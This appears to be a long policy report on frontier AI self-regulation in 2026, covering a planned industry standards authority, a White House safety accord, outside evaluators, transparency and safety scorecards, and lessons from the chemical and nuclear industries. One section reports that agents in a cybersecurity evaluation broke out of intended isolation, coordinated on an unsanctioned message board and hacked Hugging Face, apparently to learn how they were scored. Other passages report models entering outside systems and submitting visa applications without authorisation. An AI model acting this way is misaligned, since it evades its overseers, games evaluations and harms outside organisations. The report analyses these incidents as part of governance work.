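AILuminate is a partial exception, because several competitors helped to build it even though it also exposes faults. A neutral body runs the same tests on everyone and publishes only broad grades, so no company learns its rivals' specific weaknesses. This suggests that developers object less to scrutiny than to giving a competitor an advantage. But a neutral tester does not remove all their concerns. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could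 publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets.

Ehsan argues that mutual testing will last only if a rule requires it of every company. Otherwise, the first company to accept it could be the only one with written warnings on file. Such a rule would burden small developers more than large ones, which could more easily afford the extra testing. If regulators let the biggest companies certify each other, this might keep out new competitors without making any model safer.

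## 2026: the planned standards authority and the White House accord

By mid-July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published plans for outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. By the end of September, the three companies were planning their own standards body. All three had also signed an accord with President Trump in which six companies promised to hire auditors and set up internal controls.

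### Three plans for outside testing

In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for compulsory third-party audits of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to Coin Insider, the audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei based the plan on the Federal Aviation Administration because it can ground unsafe aircraft. A similar agency for AI could block a release from its first day.

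The government was already blocking models without such an agency. That month it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to want predictable rules, regardless of their views on safety.

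Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had spent months briefing rivals and officials before publishing a plan on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. Industry would provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the work. The plan has two stages:

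1. The body chooses benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier. Developers voluntarily share those models up to 30 days before release, and the body tests them for dangerous abilities and signs of deception.
2. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States. This applies to open and closed models from any country.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if it thought one necessary. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent and that the body should ideally be working before the end of the year.

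Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a more international body, a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies. Those that met its standards would get access to frontier models and markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

The Hassabis plan attracted the most support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and both Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have supervised the AI body too.

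### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored more than to steal the answers.

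OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot. It also showed a limit of the Hassabis plan. The agents did the damage during a test, and a review that starts 30 days before release cannot prevent accidents earlier in development.

Other companies reported similar incidents. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation, and Meta had also disclosed an incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

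On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on the Hassabis proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The break-in probably made the talks more urgent, but Hassabis had already been seeking support for the idea for months.

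### How FINRA works and what the AI plan lacks

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokers. It also watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees.

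FINRA is private, but its power comes from federal law. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency the law expressly allows to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry on FINRA's board.

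The three companies have kept the comparison with FINRA but not the government supervision.

| | FINRA | Hassabis proposal | Companies' plan, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokerages | Voluntary, later compulsory for frontier models | Undecided |
| Board | Public majority | Independent majority | Undecided |
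| Inspection | Examines firms and monitors trading | Tests models before release | May support others' tests or run its own |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | None announced |

A private body can impose some discipline by contract. Members could agree, for instance, to pay fines or to let the body publish the names of companies that break its rules. But a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA cannot keep selling securities.

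Even with legal powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn off investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, although at least 13 deserved it. SLCG has some interest in finding fault, because it advises law firms that bring securities cases.

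### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information reported on 24 September that the companies planned to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A detailed Chinese account of the report, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four functions:

- supporting third-party tests of models before release;
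- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying what companies must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The third of these could be the most valuable. With an agreed definition of, say, external red-teaming, researchers would no longer have to invent their own tests of whether a company had kept its word, as Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 commitments. But the companies that made the promises would also decide what counts as keeping them.

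Before turning to SAFA, the companies had wanted a partnership with the government, and the White House had drafted an executive order to create one. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before it got further involved. The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (2026) adds that the order lacked support inside the administration.

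Two large questions were still open in September. One was whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some testing, but part of the working group doubted that the centre had the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group had not settled how to divide the work.

The other was membership, since the working group did not expect to include Meta or most open-weights developers in the first round of assessments. SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough, but no reported mechanism would make them accept the standards. A voluntary body without Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would do little about the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause, which was that less careful competitors would carry on.

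The working group considered candidates for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both are experts but would have conflicts of interest. METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might need certification from a body its founder advised. Few people understand frontier models well enough for this work, and most of them already have ties to a developer or an evaluator.

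SAFA is not known to have launched by early December, and the companies have not announced its leaders or published its rules. SAFA is not yet late by the companies' own schedule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the first week of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were still calling for standards to keep people in control of AI.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

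Trump signed the accord on 29 September with six companies, represented by Sundar Pichai (Google), Amodei (Anthropic), Zuckerberg (Meta), Brockman (OpenAI), Musk (xAI) and Huang (Nvidia). Some later documents list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is part of SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general, because Trump prefers the term.

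The text takes up a single page. Mascellino describes its four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
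3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This overlaps with SAFA's purpose, and three of the six companies are involved in both. Zuckerberg and Huang, whose opposition had helped to stall the draft order, signed the accord. This version gave no outside body any power over their companies, which is a simpler explanation for their signing than a change of mind about oversight.

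Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop their own models and had signed the 2023 commitments. Nadella had endorsed the Hassabis plan in July, so their absence isn't evidence that they reject outside scrutiny. xAI, which had stayed out in 2023, did sign.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Subject | Eight promises on testing, security, openness and benefits to society | Four layers of control inside each company |
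| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts red-team models | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Who gets the results | The public, through reports on significant new models | A committee of the board |
| Deadlines | None | None at first; five added in December |
| Government follow-up | No monitoring system | Working group of a White House task force |
| Legal force | None | None |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it makes particular people responsible for seeing that the company fixes problems found in testing. The 2023 commitments did not address what a company would do with a bad test result. This matters because executives can easily ignore warnings. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety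 warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach directors who do not run the company.

Those directors will have more power at some companies than at others. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who insisted on delaying an important model could lose their seat.

The accord is weaker on openness than the companies' 2023 promise to publish the results of safety tests, because under the accord auditors report their findings to the board.

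### The deadlines of December and January

The White House task force that follows up on the accord, known as the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026).

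The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all developers that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but they discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. Stan lists them.

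| Deadline | What each company is to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Still ahead |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Still ahead |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Still ahead |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Still ahead |
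| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its commitments | Still ahead |

None of the five deadlines has passed. The roadmap will be the easiest promise to check because companies have to announce it, whereas they could keep the other four without telling the public. The last promise is also the weakest, since a company that aimed to hold a board meeting and failed would still have kept it.

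Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. This could be useful if the auditors help to improve the standards. Otherwise each company will write its own test, and six companies could all pass audits of very different strictness. Shared standards from SAFA would help, but SAFA may not exist by then.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

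Two of the six companies had already given outsiders access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

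OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR (six staff) | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
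| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

In its first results from such access, on 5 November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company is unlikely to have chosen to publish that criticism, so METR's independence was real. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment without seeing much of the basis for it.

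The comparison with bank examiners overstates how independent the resident staff are. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Nguyen and colleagues note that evaluators usually get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Resident staff are an improvement on this, but the company still decides whether they stay. Nguyen and colleagues recommend agreements that combine several years of funding with guaranteed access, including to models used only inside the company, so that a developer cannot quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

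These evaluators might also satisfy the accord's third layer, which allows an "auditor or evaluator". If so, the December deadline will require little new from Anthropic and OpenAI, but more from Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

### Is self-policing enough?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In September, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the industry's self-policing. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but told Hassabis's supporters that they needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. Hassabis had outlined such a roadmap, but the companies' plan for SAFA is not known to include one.

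Supporters give different reasons for accepting a voluntary accord. Sacks saw it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model but thinks it may be the best anyone can get from this administration.

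The practical argument is the strongest of these. Companies can hire auditors in weeks, whereas Congress passed no frontier AI law in the three years after the first White House commitments. A company that has already built the controls should also find a later law easier to accept.

The accord may have more force than its wording suggests, because the administration showed in June that it could freeze a company's models. A developer that ignored the task force would be taking a risk. But this pressure depends on what officials want at the time. Companies cannot reliably predict which failures will lead to a penalty, and the public has no assurance that officials will treat every company alike.

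Three bills before Congress would replace discretion with law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

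The SAFE AI Act would have caught more of the recent accidents than a review before public release, because it covers a company's own use of a model. It was the only one of the three with support from both parties, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress acts quickly, oversight will therefore depend mostly on voluntary arrangements in the meantime.

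### Smaller developers and the cartel charge

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere had faced a milder version of this complaint in 2022, over the deployment guidance it wrote with OpenAI and AI21 Labs. His objection could still be valid, and the stakes are higher now because SAFA would certify auditors and might test other companies' models.

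Part of the worry is the cost of certification. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis would address this by exempting every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and by giving open-source developers seats on the board.

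The exemption would protect most small developers, but not the open-weights developers that come closest to the frontier. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the Hassabis plan, a model like that would need testing. This makes sense for safety, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. But the benchmark threshold for testing also affects who can compete, so the developers that would gain most from a low threshold should not choose it.

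The cartel charge is most serious where a standards body would coordinate a slowdown. Three rivals that agreed to delay their models could face the antitrust problems that make companies wary of joint pauses. FINRA differs in that the SEC supervises it, and courts have sometimes exempted securities self-regulation from antitrust law because of such supervision. The three companies went ahead without a government supervisor, and so gave up what would have been their best defense of a joint slowdown. Common rules for reporting incidents or certifying auditors carry less risk, provided outsiders can meet them on the same terms.

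Industry money creates a further conflict. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They suggest that neutral funders pay for writing the standards, developers pay for shared testing tools, and research institutes and civil society groups run the evaluations. This would answer much of Gomez's complaint, because no developer could use its money to influence the definition of a safe model. It would also require Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give up writing the standards, which is their main purpose in setting up SAFA.

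## Whether company conduct improved overall, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, more developers began testing their models for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders test them before release. But according to press reports, OpenAI cut its testing time sharply, and the biggest American developers disclosed roughly as much about their models in 2025 as in 2023. Two scorecards cover enough companies and years to show such trends, but neither was designed to show whether voluntary initiatives caused them. Researchers have studied that question more carefully in the chemical and nuclear industries.

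### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published this index three times. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each developer discloses. About a third of the questions cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the developer's main model, another third cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and the rest cover what happens after release.

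| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who prepared the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

No 2026 edition is known to have appeared by early December.

The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024 companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) kept only nine questions unchanged and made some of the others stricter. For instance, a company no longer earns a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation". Stanford University (2025) included a caveat about the new criteria when it announced the lower average.

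Following the same companies over time removes one source of error. Six appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

Excluding AI21 Labs, which is not a frontier developer, the average score was 38 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top of this group to the bottom, while Amazon more than tripled its score.

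Some of the decline since 2024 is certainly real, because companies stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. It had described in GPT-4's system card how it warned, suspended and banned people who broke its rules, but wrote much less about enforcement in the card for o3. Meta had published how many chips it used for training, but later gave only the type of chip and the total hours.

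A company can hide its training data and still test thoroughly, so none of this proves that the models became less safe. The scores most closely related to safety were higher in 2025 than in 2023. Companies earned 24% of the points on risks and 26% on safeguards in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), compared with 32% and 37% in 2025. This is only a rough comparison because the questions and companies had changed.

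The security of model weights also looks better. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence on it from 11 of 16 companies at the end of 2024, but Wan and colleagues later found that eight of 13 disclosed how they prevented theft. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their own index, which led some companies to publish the information. That is plausible, because a company would be embarrassed to leave the question blank on a form.

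Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their model for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices. Its July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. It was still the latest edition on the institute's website at the start of December.

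| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The three leaders improved during 2025 and then stopped improving. OpenAI's latest drop means little, because its score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+, and the institute still gives it a C+ in one sentence of its own report. xAI's fall is more serious. Reviewers gave it an F for current harms, citing Grok's sexual deepfakes, and it had also stopped answering the institute's survey.

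Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the July report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The report does describe weaker promises to pause, but the leading companies' grades hardly changed.

Readers have good reasons not to rely heavily on these grades. The institute campaigns on AI, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but each reviewer decides how to weight them and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much either indicator counted.

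The confidentiality also makes changes in grades hard to interpret. In 2026 the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and a company's grade could fall because of the new reviewer or the new indicators. The transparency index is easier to check because two people score every question independently, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time.

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades also do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

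The two scorecards can diverge widely, as they did for Meta. Its transparency score fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025, when it published no technical report for Llama 4, but its safety grade rose in 2026 after it released a fuller framework and tested its new model, Muse Spark, more widely.

### How many developers allow outside testing

The evidence behind the safety grades is more useful than the grades themselves. In early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test their models for dangerous autonomous behaviour. By mid-2026, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index described outside testing of their main model before release.

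| Company and model | Outside organisations named | Longest continuous access | When testing finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | Two to three weeks | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 | Not disclosed | Before broad internal use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Two to three weeks | After broad internal use |

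Z.ai stated that it had commissioned no such tests, and the other four companies described none.

The number of testers is a poor measure of scrutiny. Google DeepMind pays its testers and has the final say over the summary it publishes. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish what they find before release. The outside tests of GPT-5.5 also ended late, when OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely.

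None of the nine companies had independent experts check its safety evaluations of these models. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The audit will cover whether a developer follows its safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether its safety tests are any good.

### How long testing lasts

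No company publishes the number of days it spends testing each model. The available figures come from company statements and press reports and measure different things.

| Release | Model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | More than six months of safety work after training, according to OpenAI |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | One week of internal tests, according to the Washington Post |
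| April 2025 | o3 | Less than a week for some testers, according to the Financial Times |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Two to three weeks for the outside tester with the longest access, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. It told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

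Automation plausibly explains part of the change, since software can run thousands of test questions overnight. Companies also release models more often than in 2023, and a small update needs less testing than a new generation. But some dangers take time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that certain dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing.

Human uplift trials, the slowest kind of test, have become rarer. In these trials, researchers give some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they carry out a task related to, say, biological weapons. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) helped fund a laboratory trial that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Future of Life Institute found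 no trial of any of the nine main models it assessed in 2026. The decline is consistent with shorter testing, though cost may also explain it.

*AISN #77* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after a preview for government-vetted partners (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Because governments have begun to lengthen the release process, that delay is not evidence of voluntary restraint.

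### Whether system cards appear on release day

The delay between a model's release and its system card is easier to measure.

| Model | Release | Delay before the system or model card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | None |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card published |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | None |
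| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Six weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | None |

These are prominent cases, and a full count of releases might show a better or worse record. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. That reasoning is defensible for a model weaker than others on the market, but it lets the company decide when its promise applies.

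Delayed model cards were most common in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so punctuality seems to have improved since. Any further improvement will owe less to voluntary promises, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

### Two tests of self-regulation from other industries

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the end of the decade, the American chemical industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt.

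A study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, published in 2000, compared the plants of the programme's members with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that federal law made factories report every year, whether or not their owners had joined, and weighted them by toxicity. Members improved more slowly than non-members. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, found that participation raised a plant's pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

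King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. The association did not send independent inspectors or expel members for poor performance, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without spending money on cleaner plants. The association later required independent certification.

American nuclear operators did more to police each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every operator of a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shares the grades with the operators' chief executives as a group, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year in the early 1990s.

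This is weaker evidence than King and Lenox had, because there were no non-members to compare with and the federal regulator became stricter at the same time. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s, nevertheless credited it with much of the improvement. He also showed how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. After the regulator closed the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty, INPO's criticism helped force out the company's leaders.

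Inspection backed by penalties is the most likely reason for the different results. INPO keeps its reports from the public, so self-regulation can work without public reports if rivals, insurers and a regulator can act on the findings. AI developers may find this model harder to copy because they compete directly, whereas nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies and lost few customers by helping each other.

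### Which AI initiatives researchers could test

No known study of this kind covers any AI initiative. Existing comparisons mostly reflect what sort of company joins. For example, companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored 11 points higher on the 2025 transparency index than those that did not, but Wan and colleagues think the code was too new to have affected the scores.

Changes over time are better evidence of whether membership helped. All five FMF members that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025 became less transparent, losing 11 points on average. The average for the four other companies scored in both years hardly changed, although IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37. These results show no sign that membership helped. But nine companies is a very small sample, and the FMF never promised to make its members disclose their training data or energy use.

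The 2023 White House pledge is better suited to testing whether signing changed company conduct, because companies signed it in three rounds and researchers could check whether each group changed afterward. Researchers could also study the September 2026 accord, using Microsoft and Amazon as the comparison. They would need to record each company's testing time, outside testers and serious incidents now, before the signatories hire their auditors. With so few companies, they could detect only a large effect.

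Even with more companies, researchers would face two obstacles. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined most of the initiatives, often within months of each other, so it is hard to separate one initiative's effect from another's. Researchers also lack an equivalent of the chemical industry's compulsory emissions data. California's annual summaries of the incidents reported under SB 53, due from 2027, will be anonymous, so researchers could compare signatories with other companies only if the state gave them the underlying reports in confidence.
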